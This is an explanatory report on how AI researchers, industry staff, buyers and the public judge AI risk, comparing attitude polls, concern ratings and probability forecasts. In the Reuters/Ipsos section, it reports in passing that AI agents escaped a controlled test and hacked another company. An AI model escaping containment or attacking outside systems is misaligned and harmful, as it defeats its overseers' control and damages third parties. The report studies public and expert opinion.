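# How AI risk judgments differ across builders, sellers, buyers and the public

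## Four roles and three ways of asking about risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing prose, recognising a face or proving a theorem. AI risk is the possibility that this software will harm things people value. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) takes this broad definition from the sociologist Eugene Rosa. It covers lost livelihoods, weakened democracies, injuries and deaths. The most extreme harm it covers is human extinction, which some AI researchers take seriously and others dismiss.

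People's judgments of how large these risks are vary partly with their connection to the technology. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, surveyed AI experts and the general public and found that the experts were more hopeful about AI's effect on the country. The experts may be more hopeful because they know more about AI, because their careers depend on it, or because its harms are unlikely to affect them. The two groups may also have had different things in mind when they answered. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know who is answering and what kind of question they were asked.

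### Builders, sellers, buyers and the public

| Role | Who belongs to it | Who usually stands for it in studies |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Someone who researches, designs or trains AI systems, in a company or a university | Authors of AI papers; less often, company staff |
| Seller | Someone whose job is to market, finance or speak for AI products, including company executives | Executives of AI companies |
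| Buyer | Someone who decides whether an organisation adopts AI, or who answers for its use there | Executives and managers in other industries; public officials |
| Public | Adults whom a pollster picks without regard to any professional tie to AI | National random samples |

In this report, someone who uses a chatbot at home is a member of the public, and a hospital manager who signs the contract for a diagnostic system is a buyer.

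The groups surveyed match the four roles only loosely. Builders are the best covered, because they publish and their names are easy to collect. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published at six leading AI venues. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to researchers with papers on a large preprint site and analysed 4,260 replies from the summer of 2024. 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Staff of the companies that train the most advanced models are much harder to find in the data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 272 specialists in AI risk, only 9 of whom said they worked for a frontier AI company.

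"Expert" is a broader category than "builder". Pew Research Center drew its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some on technical research and others on the business of AI or its use in health care, finance and government. Pew says all 1,013 confirmed that their work or research relates to AI, but a machine-learning professor, a start-up's head of sales and a bank's technology chief could all have met that criterion. Pew cautions that the results represent only the experts who responded.

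Sellers and buyers of AI tend to end up in the same category. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) sorts earlier AI surveys by audience into the general public, AI experts, and elites "such as CEOs, academics and policymakers". The elites would include both the chief executive of an AI company and the chief executive of an insurer considering buying its product.

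Survey results for the public depend heavily on how the pollster finds people. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) accepts only surveys that recruit at random, by dialling generated phone numbers or writing to randomly chosen addresses. Polls that anyone can join online may be badly wrong. Roser's example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3%.

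Some comparisons of builders and the public fall short of this standard. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) recruited participants through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and let them declare their own role. It then excluded self-described practitioners who rated their own general or technical knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. That left 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. This sample can suggest where the two groups might differ, but it can't be used to estimate what a whole population thinks.

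The roles also overlap. A founder who designs a model and pitches it to investors is both a builder and a seller. An engineer at the same company is also a member of the public, and a random national sample will occasionally include such engineers. It is therefore often more useful to ask which role someone is speaking from than to assign them a single role.

A separate distinction is between insiders, who have non-public knowledge of AI systems through their work on them, and outsiders, who do not. Many builders are outsiders to the newest systems. A professor may have published on neural networks for twenty years without ever seeing the internal tests of an unreleased commercial model. An insider at one company may also know a competitor's models only from the press. Most respondents to the big researcher surveys work in universities, so their answers are a poor guide to what people inside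 the leading companies believe.

### What a role changes

A person's role affects what they know, what they stand to gain or lose, and which harms are likely to reach them. Because these factors usually vary together, researchers cannot tell from a simple comparison of two groups which factor explains a difference in how the groups judge risk.

The four roles differ first in what they know. Builders understand how the systems work and how fast they have improved, but they do not necessarily know what the systems will do to a labour market or an election. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack expertise in the non-technical forces that shape the technology's path. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe) found that many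 experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned. Familiarity could increase concern, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about safety. Buyers and the public have knowledge of their own. A ward nurse, for example, may know better than any engineer what happens when a busy colleague stops checking the machine's advice.

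People's views may also depend on what they stand to gain or lose from AI. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be free to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders, and 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since AI jobs pay well and easy access to data speeds up the work that leads to promotion, while many other people's jobs are under threat. They also suggest that practitioners may see licensing as slow and expensive. O'Donovan and colleagues' larger survey offers little support for the financial explanation. In that survey, 43% of researchers in industry and 47% of those in universities wanted companies to get explicit permission, and the difference was not significant. But academics need data too, so comparing the two sectors doesn't isolate the effect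 of self-interest.

Exposure is easy to confuse with stake. Engineers who get rich from a translation system have a stake in it, while a translator who may lose work to it is exposed to it. Fraud, job loss and wrongly refused loans harm only some people, so differences in exposure could well explain why a builder and a call-centre worker feel differently about automation. They explain much less about a disagreement over human extinction, because both people would die.

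### Attitudes, ratings and probabilities

Researchers ask people about risk in three main ways, and the choice of method can change which group looks more worried.

Attitude questions measure how people feel about AI or whether they think it will do more good or harm overall. Pew regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited or more excited than concerned, with a middle answer also available. In June 2026, Roser reports, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked a few months earlier whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good. Concern led in both polls, but the middle option matters a good deal, because enthusiasts seem much rarer at 9% than at 34%.

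A rating scale has people grade each item by degree, say from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It allows more detail and lets researchers measure good and bad expectations separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, uses four items for perceived benefits and another four for perceived risks, because a person may well see AI as both highly beneficial and highly risky. But the grades have no fixed meaning. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, from none to extreme, and the spread of false information ranked highest. They admit that they cannot tell from the answers whether people found a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous, or both.

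A probability question asks for the chance of a defined event by a given date, so the answer can be compared with what happened once that date arrives. But small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and separately when they would do so in every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though one would expect similar dates. Even when the event was the same, researchers asked to name a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

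The format of the number matters too, most of all when the chance is small. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", though the two are equal. Format can also change the estimates people give. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed to a passage in the institute's report on its 2022 forecasting tournament. It said that members of the public who answered extinction questions in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom came with considered views, and among practised forecasters, but nobody in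 the discussion could say how much smaller.

O'Donovan and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to asking researchers for the probability of catastrophe. They think the question treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future, and that the resulting figure hides how varied and unsure their views are. Their own survey used tick-lists, agree-disagree scales and an open question about what worries each respondent most. The objection is fair when a headline quotes a single median. It is weaker as a criticism of the method, because the full spread of probabilities shows disagreement quite clearly, and because a forecast about a dated event can turn out to be wrong, unlike a report of feeling "somewhat concerned".

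### An excited researcher and a worried neighbour

An invented case shows how far the answers can come apart. A researcher puts 80% on AI bringing large benefits by 2050, 10% on it causing a disaster, and the last 10% on nothing much either way. A neighbour puts 10% on large benefits and 4% on disaster, and otherwise expects little change. Suppose both think the disaster would be five times as bad as the benefits would be good. Score the benefits as +1 and the disaster as −5:

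- Researcher: 0.80 × 1 − 0.10 × 5 = +0.3
- Neighbour: 0.10 × 1 − 0.04 × 5 = −0.1

The researcher can truthfully tell a pollster "more excited than concerned", and the neighbour can truthfully say the reverse, even though the researcher thinks disaster is two and a half times as likely. They have the same values, and their moods differ only because the researcher expects greater benefits. People answering a poll report a feeling rather than calculate, but the example shows that someone can consistently be more excited than another person while thinking disaster more likely.

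Real respondents combine hope and alarm in the same way. Among the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, 68% thought very advanced AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48%, or about a third of the whole sample, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. One group can also be both more hopeful and more alarmed than another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit the United States. A few weeks later, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they also gave higher odds of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050.

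### Four judgments inside one

A statement such as "AI is too risky" bundles together at least four judgments:

1. Arrival: will a given capability exist by a given date?
2. Harm: if it does exist, will it cause harm?
3. Severity: how bad would that harm be?
4. Acceptability: is the risk worth running?

The chance of an AI disaster is the chance that a dangerous capability arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes disaster if it does. Two people might both put the chance of disaster by 2050 at 5% for different reasons. One thinks the capability has a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does. The other is certain that it will arrive and puts the chance of disaster at 5%. If the capability arrives early and neither learns anything new about its dangers, the first person's estimate rises to 50% and the second person's stays at 5%.

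Grace and colleagues ask about timing and outcomes separately. They ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then tell respondents to assume it exists before asking how good or bad it will be in the long run. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50% chance of arrival moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. So researchers expected the technology much sooner but were not more pessimistic about what it would do. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly has its panel estimate the chance of catastrophe separately for slow and rapid AI progress.

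Severity needs its own question because people who agree that a harm is coming can disagree about how bad it will be. "Job losses" might mean a hard year of retraining or the end of paid work for most adults. Concern ratings usually combine severity with likelihood, and attitude questions also include expected benefits. A gap between builders and the public on an attitude question could therefore come from any of the four judgments, or from the benefits alone.

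Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment. Someone who is badly wrong about arrival or harm will probably judge acceptability badly too, but skill in training neural networks doesn't settle how much danger a society should accept in exchange for better medicine, or whether a risk may be imposed on people who never agreed to it. A large majority of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worried that AI would hurt some members of the public more than others. A builder who expects to share in the gains and a clerk who expects to lose a job could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

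## What AI researchers and the public say they worry about

Pew mostly asked AI experts and the American public about their attitudes to AI, so the answers mix fear of harm with hope of benefit. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On Pew's regular question about AI in daily life, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. In both groups, 38% were equally excited and concerned.

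How much these gaps mean depends on who the experts were. The public sample was 5,410 adults who answered in August 2024, from a panel that Pew recruits at random. For the experts, Pew's researchers listed 8,377 people who had spoken or published at the 21 conferences and found email addresses for 7,933. Very few people replied to the first invitations, so the researchers waited for the academic year to start, rewrote the invitation and offered a $25 gift card. By the end of October they had 1,013 completed surveys, or 12% of the list. Two-thirds of these respondents worked at universities and 21% at private companies. Students made up 40% of the respondents, and 74% were men.

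Because 88% of the people on the list didn't reply, enthusiasts could be over-represented among those who did. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. For the share of hopeful people on the full list to be as low as the public's, only about 12% of those who didn't reply could have been hopeful, which is a smaller share than among the public.

The shortage of women among the experts affects the result somewhat more. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. Men were also more hopeful than women among the public, but the gap was smaller (22% against 12%). Women experts were therefore more hopeful than men in the public.

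On most questions, experts' answers differed less by employer than by gender. Pew found that 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The large split was over the companies themselves. 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, or may be loyal to them. Working for a company can't explain most of the gap between experts and the public, because university experts were also more than three times as likely as the public to expect a positive effect.

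Most experts (76%) also thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally, while 15% expected harm. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. Experience may explain some of this difference. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and among people who had used one, 61% of experts and 33% of the public called it extremely or very helpful. But people who find AI useful are also more likely to make a career of it, so the experts' enthusiasm may have led to their experience as much as it resulted from it.

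### Jobs and regulation

The public is much more worried than experts about job losses from AI. In the public, 64% thought AI would leave the country with fewer jobs in 20 years, compared with 39% of experts, and 56% were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of experts.

The answers about particular occupations were quite different. Averaged over the ten occupations Pew asked about, 45% of both the public and experts expected job losses. The two groups also gave the same answer for cashiers (73%) and nearly the same answers for journalists and software engineers. The public was more pessimistic about teachers (43% against 31%) and doctors (28% against 18%), while experts were more pessimistic about lawyers (38% against 23%) and truck drivers (62% against 33%).

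So the experts expected as much disruption in these occupations as the public did, but were much less likely to expect fewer jobs overall. They may have assumed that new kinds of work would make up for the losses, since 19% of them expected AI to create more jobs than it removed, compared with 5% of the public. Or people may have had other occupations in mind when they thought about the whole economy. We can't tell from Pew's questions which explanation is right.

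The two groups largely agree on regulation. 58% of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts can evidently be excited about AI and still want the government to restrain the companies that sell it. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and most had little or no confidence in companies to use it responsibly. Slightly more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

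### What researchers name as their main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked a larger and more international group more questions about harm. They collected 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024 and emailed 99,516 of the authors, chosen at random. The respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. For the public's views, the team used earlier surveys of British adults, mainly one run in 2023 by the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency. They therefore compared researchers around the world with the public of one country a year earlier. The team found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest.

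Researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the public, the figures were 57% and 28%. When shown a list of ways AI might improve lives, fewer than 1% of researchers said it could have no positive impact, compared with 36% of the public.

From a list of possible harms, AI researchers and the public most often picked the same three: disinformation, the use of people's data without their consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. These choices don't measure how bad people expect each harm to be.

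The UCL team also asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 3,718 did so. Ananya Karanam, the team's main coder, read the answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories after an attempt to sort them with software failed. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm to humanity.

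O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. It shows that extinction is not what most researchers worry about first, but not that they think it very unlikely. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and still write "misinformation" because misinformation is already happening.

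The figure for existential risk also depends on how finely the coder divided the answers. Separate categories covered "alignment and control", the worry that AI systems will not follow human values or stay under human control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 10.4%, or a little less if some answers carried more than one code, which is about the same share as malicious use. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) acknowledges that more people worried about control or alignment than about extinction itself. But malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use can also be grouped, and together they appeared in nearly 25% of answers. However the answers are grouped, more researchers worried about what people will do with AI than about what AI might do by itself.

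The researchers' worries varied with whether they agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, as 51% did. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though the UCL team left the term undefined. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who doubted that AGI is inevitable, compared with 2% of those who expected AGI. The people who expected AGI were also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. It seems that believing AI will be powerful can make people more eager to build it as well as more afraid of it.

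Company researchers differed only a little from university researchers. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. More of them named hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. About the same share of each group named existential risk. These differences don't suggest that company researchers have a distinct view of AI's harms. O'Donovan and colleagues link the variety of views among researchers to the "certainty trough", the claim that a technology's committed users are surer of it than its makers or its opponents.

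### The argument over probability surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues criticised surveys that ask for the probability of catastrophe, chiefly the one by Grace and colleagues. They objected to its questions and pointed out that an organisation focused on existential risk had run it. This raises the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part.

Katja Grace, who has led that survey four times, replied to such criticisms in an *FAQ*. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, published it in October 2025, after an earlier release of the UCL results. Grace's team wrote to every eligible author it could reach, offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so the questions about extinction can't have driven many away. Grace also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to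 the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the median.

Grace then compared response rates, putting the UCL survey's at 4% and the 2023 AI Impacts survey's at 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report theirs as 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct but count different groups. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and 4,260 finished it and ticked the consent form (4.3%). AI Impacts' 15% is the share who entered any answer, and 14% reached the last question. The fair comparison is therefore roughly 15% against 7.6% for people who started, or 14% against 5.3% for people who finished, so AI Impacts' rate is still about twice as high or more. The UCL team did not pay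 respondents, and it accepts that people who like answering such questions are probably over-represented.

Grace gives two reasons for asking researchers to guess. First, many people had assumed that nobody working in AI took extinction seriously, and even rough guesses disprove that. Second, governments bet on the future whenever they speed up a technology or hold it back, and without stated guesses they would rely on unstated ones. Besides the answers' sensitivity to wording, Grace concedes that some researchers who gave a high chance of an "extremely bad" outcome may not have had extinction in mind.

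The reply answers the charge of bias better than the complaint about framing. The UCL team's categories show that many more researchers name misuse than extinction as their main worry, which Grace and colleagues' probabilities don't show. But the categories leave out how likely those researchers think a catastrophe is. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, and an accurate account of what researchers think needs both.

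### The American public in 2026

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose sharply during the first months of mass-market chatbots and has barely changed since. In November 2021, 37% told Pew they were more concerned, and 18% were more excited. Concern stood at 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and reached 52% by August 2023. It was 51% a year later, and Roser reports 52% for June 2026, after three years of further progress in AI.

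Other polling suggests that worry was still growing in the second half of 2026. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier, and 11% said the effect was positive. The 3-point rise is no larger than the poll's margin of error, so it might be chance. The other half were unsure or gave no answer, which suggests that many people are undecided about AI's effect so far.

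They were more willing to say what should happen next. More respondents thought slowing AI development would be good (55%) than bad (13%), and 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The poll came after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and after a researcher left its rival Anthropic, warning of a threat to humanity. Most respondents (69%) said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight. The answers may partly reflect that week's headlines.

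A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found similar views. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% thought it was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

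Americans now fear AI's effect on institutions as well as on their own work. Each year Chapman University in California asks a national sample how much they fear each of many things. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25. Chapman published the results in October but ran the survey in the spring, before the summer's security incidents. Heavy users of AI feared it less, which is consistent with the difference between Pew's experts and the public, but it is again unclear whether using AI reduces fear or less fearful people use it more.

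In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned. This combined 73% can't be compared directly with the 3.4% of researchers who named existential risk, because Quinnipiac suggested the danger and asked people to rate it, whereas the UCL team asked researchers to pick one worry out of everything they could think of. If the public were asked the UCL team's open question, probably few people would name extinction first either.

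Concern about AI is common in both parties, but more so among Democrats. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

The pattern by age is less clear. In Pew's 2024 survey, 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of those aged 65 or over. In the AP-NORC poll two years later, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. The polls asked different questions, and someone can enjoy using AI and still want it to slow down. But young people's views may also have changed, since they have had two more years to think about what AI will do to their first jobs.

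None of these polls can show whether the gap between the public and researchers has grown. Pew's expert figures come from 2024, and researchers' views may also have changed since then. Comparing them with the public's answers from 2026 would confuse a difference between the two groups with a change over time.

### Where the two groups differ most

Researchers and the public disagree more about what good AI will do than about which harms to worry about. This can be checked within a single set of questions in Pew's 2024 data. Each respondent saw five of ten areas of life and could say whether AI's effect on each over 20 years would be positive, negative, equally both, or unclear to them.

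| Area | Positive: public | Positive: experts | Negative: public | Negative: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 36% | 9% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% | 31% | 9% |
| Medical care | 44% | 84% | 19% | 4% |
| School education | 24% | 61% | 34% | 20% |
| Arts and entertainment | 20% | 48% | 39% | 28% |
| The environment | 20% | 36% | 25% | 38% |
| Criminal justice | 18% | 32% | 32% | 31% |
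| Personal relationships | 8% | 21% | 47% | 43% |
| News | 10% | 18% | 51% | 56% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% | 50% | 61% |

*Source: McClain and colleagues. Some figures are sums of rounded numbers and may be a point out.*

Averaged over the ten areas, 45% of experts and 20% of the public expected a positive effect, a gap of 25 points. An average of 30% of experts and 36% of the public expected a negative effect, a gap of only 6 points. This gap was smaller partly because experts were more pessimistic than the public about elections, news and the environment, which offset their optimism about work and the economy.

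The public was also much less sure. On average, 21% of the public answered "not sure", compared with 6% of experts. Among people who gave a definite answer, the gap on benefits shrinks slightly to 23 points and the gap on harms grows to 14. The groups still differ more on benefits than on harms, but by less than in the raw figures.

Pew's findings on seven specific worries resemble the UCL team's findings on harms. The same three worries ranked highest among both the public and experts: inaccurate information, the use of AI to impersonate people, and the misuse of personal data. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions. The groups differed on job loss and the loss of human connection, with 57% of the public and 37% of experts highly concerned about the latter. AI researchers with good prospects may not expect to suffer either of these harms.

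Experts and the public can agree on which risks worry them and still disagree about how likely AI is to cause major harm overall. Among the public, 35% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20% of experts. The gap was much wider on productivity, where 74% of experts and 17% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive.

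Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) approached the question differently in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*. They measured perceived risks and perceived benefits separately, and then used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to sort people by the pattern of their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
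|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists most often saw AI as both very risky and very beneficial, a view held by only about one in five members of the public. The "positive" group appears to be people who saw high benefits and low risks, and the "sceptical" group the reverse. On that reading, about 62% of scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits, while about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks.

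These answers are probably older than the article's date suggests. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) describes a survey with the same number of scientists, 2,352, and the same response rate, 8%. It went out in March and April 2022 to US-based scientists who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Bao also found that scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk and that scientists saw more benefit. If it is the same survey, the difference over benefits predates ChatGPT, which gave most people their first chance to try the technology.

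## What probabilities each group gives to AI disasters

The public looks more worried about AI than the people who build it when researchers ask about attitudes, but the order can reverse when they ask for the probability of a defined disaster. Loakman and Lin found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. Pew found a wider gap, 56% against 17%.

The best evidence on these probabilities comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, superforecasters (people who forecast accurately in past tournaments) and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters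 and 35% among the public.

A few weeks earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same panel how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years and how fast AI would improve. The groups' answers fell in the same order on all three questions.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
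| Median forecast for AI completing 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Median chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |

*Source: Forecasting Research Institute.*

The most hopeful group also gave the highest odds of serious harm. The middle row may explain why. Someone who expects AI to do a day's skilled work by 2028 will probably also expect companies and governments to rely on it heavily well before 2050, giving it more chances both to help and to go wrong. Someone who expects this a decade later has less reason to expect either. In LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, the public had already predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%.

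The disaster in the question is also fairly small, since fifty deaths is the toll of one bad train crash. Panel members most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If it does happen, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

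These results could be true of the same people as Pew's 2024 finding, though the two seem to conflict. Pew found that a larger share of the public than of experts thought major harm to humans extremely or very likely. An expert who puts the chance at 62% might well choose "somewhat likely", while the public could contain a large minority who feel sure of harm and a majority who doubt it. Pew also left "major harm" undefined.

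LEAP's public sample is not quite typical. It has about 1,400 people, mostly keen participants in earlier research, and the institute reweights the sample to match the US population. In it, 42% were hopeful about AI, far above Pew's 17%, although LEAP's experts were about as hopeful as Pew's. A more typical sample might give a different figure from 35%. The reversal still holds within the panel, because LEAP's public was less hopeful than its experts but still gave lower odds of harm.

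### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The institute also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people) within a five-year period. Panel members answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

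| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Source: Forecasting Research Institute.*

Without either assumption, the experts gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 to a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The same experts gave a 62% chance to a disaster by 2050 that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. A journalist could therefore use this survey to report that experts think an AI disaster is likely or very unlikely, depending on the size of the disaster.

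If progress is rapid, the estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high, and the estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

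Experts who expected rapid progress to bring more danger saw AI itself as a source of that danger. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. When the institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert separately, the median was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. These shares depend partly on what counts as caused by AI. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered the routes that don't involve AI large risks in their own right.

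The institute's summary gives these catastrophe figures only for experts, so it doesn't show whether the public would again give lower probabilities than experts. We also shouldn't assume that superforecasters would again give higher ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that in long-range forecasting research, specialists have often given much higher odds of extreme outcomes than superforecasters.

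How much the rapid-progress figures matter depends on how likely rapid progress is, and LEAP's first report contained an error about that likelihood. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. In fact, the institute had asked experts to forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The expected share of panellists choosing a scenario can differ a lot from the probability that the scenario happens.

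Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. The expert thinks 80% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it came, and that 20% would call progress rapid even if it wasn't. The expected vote is then:

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%

This expert would correctly answer 26% while believing that the chance is 10%. Readers spotted the problem, and the institute corrected its wording. It had asked about votes because it wants to score the forecasts later, and people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% is hard to interpret even with the corrected wording. The error doesn't affect the catastrophe figures in the table, since the panel gave those on the assumption that progress would be slow or rapid.

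In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. On average, the economists gave a combined 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress.

### Differences between professions

If a person's role strongly shaped these forecasts, company staff, academics and policy researchers should give noticeably different numbers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can test this better than most surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. They were chosen for their standing in their fields, and they answer some questions more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),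 a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such repetition may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

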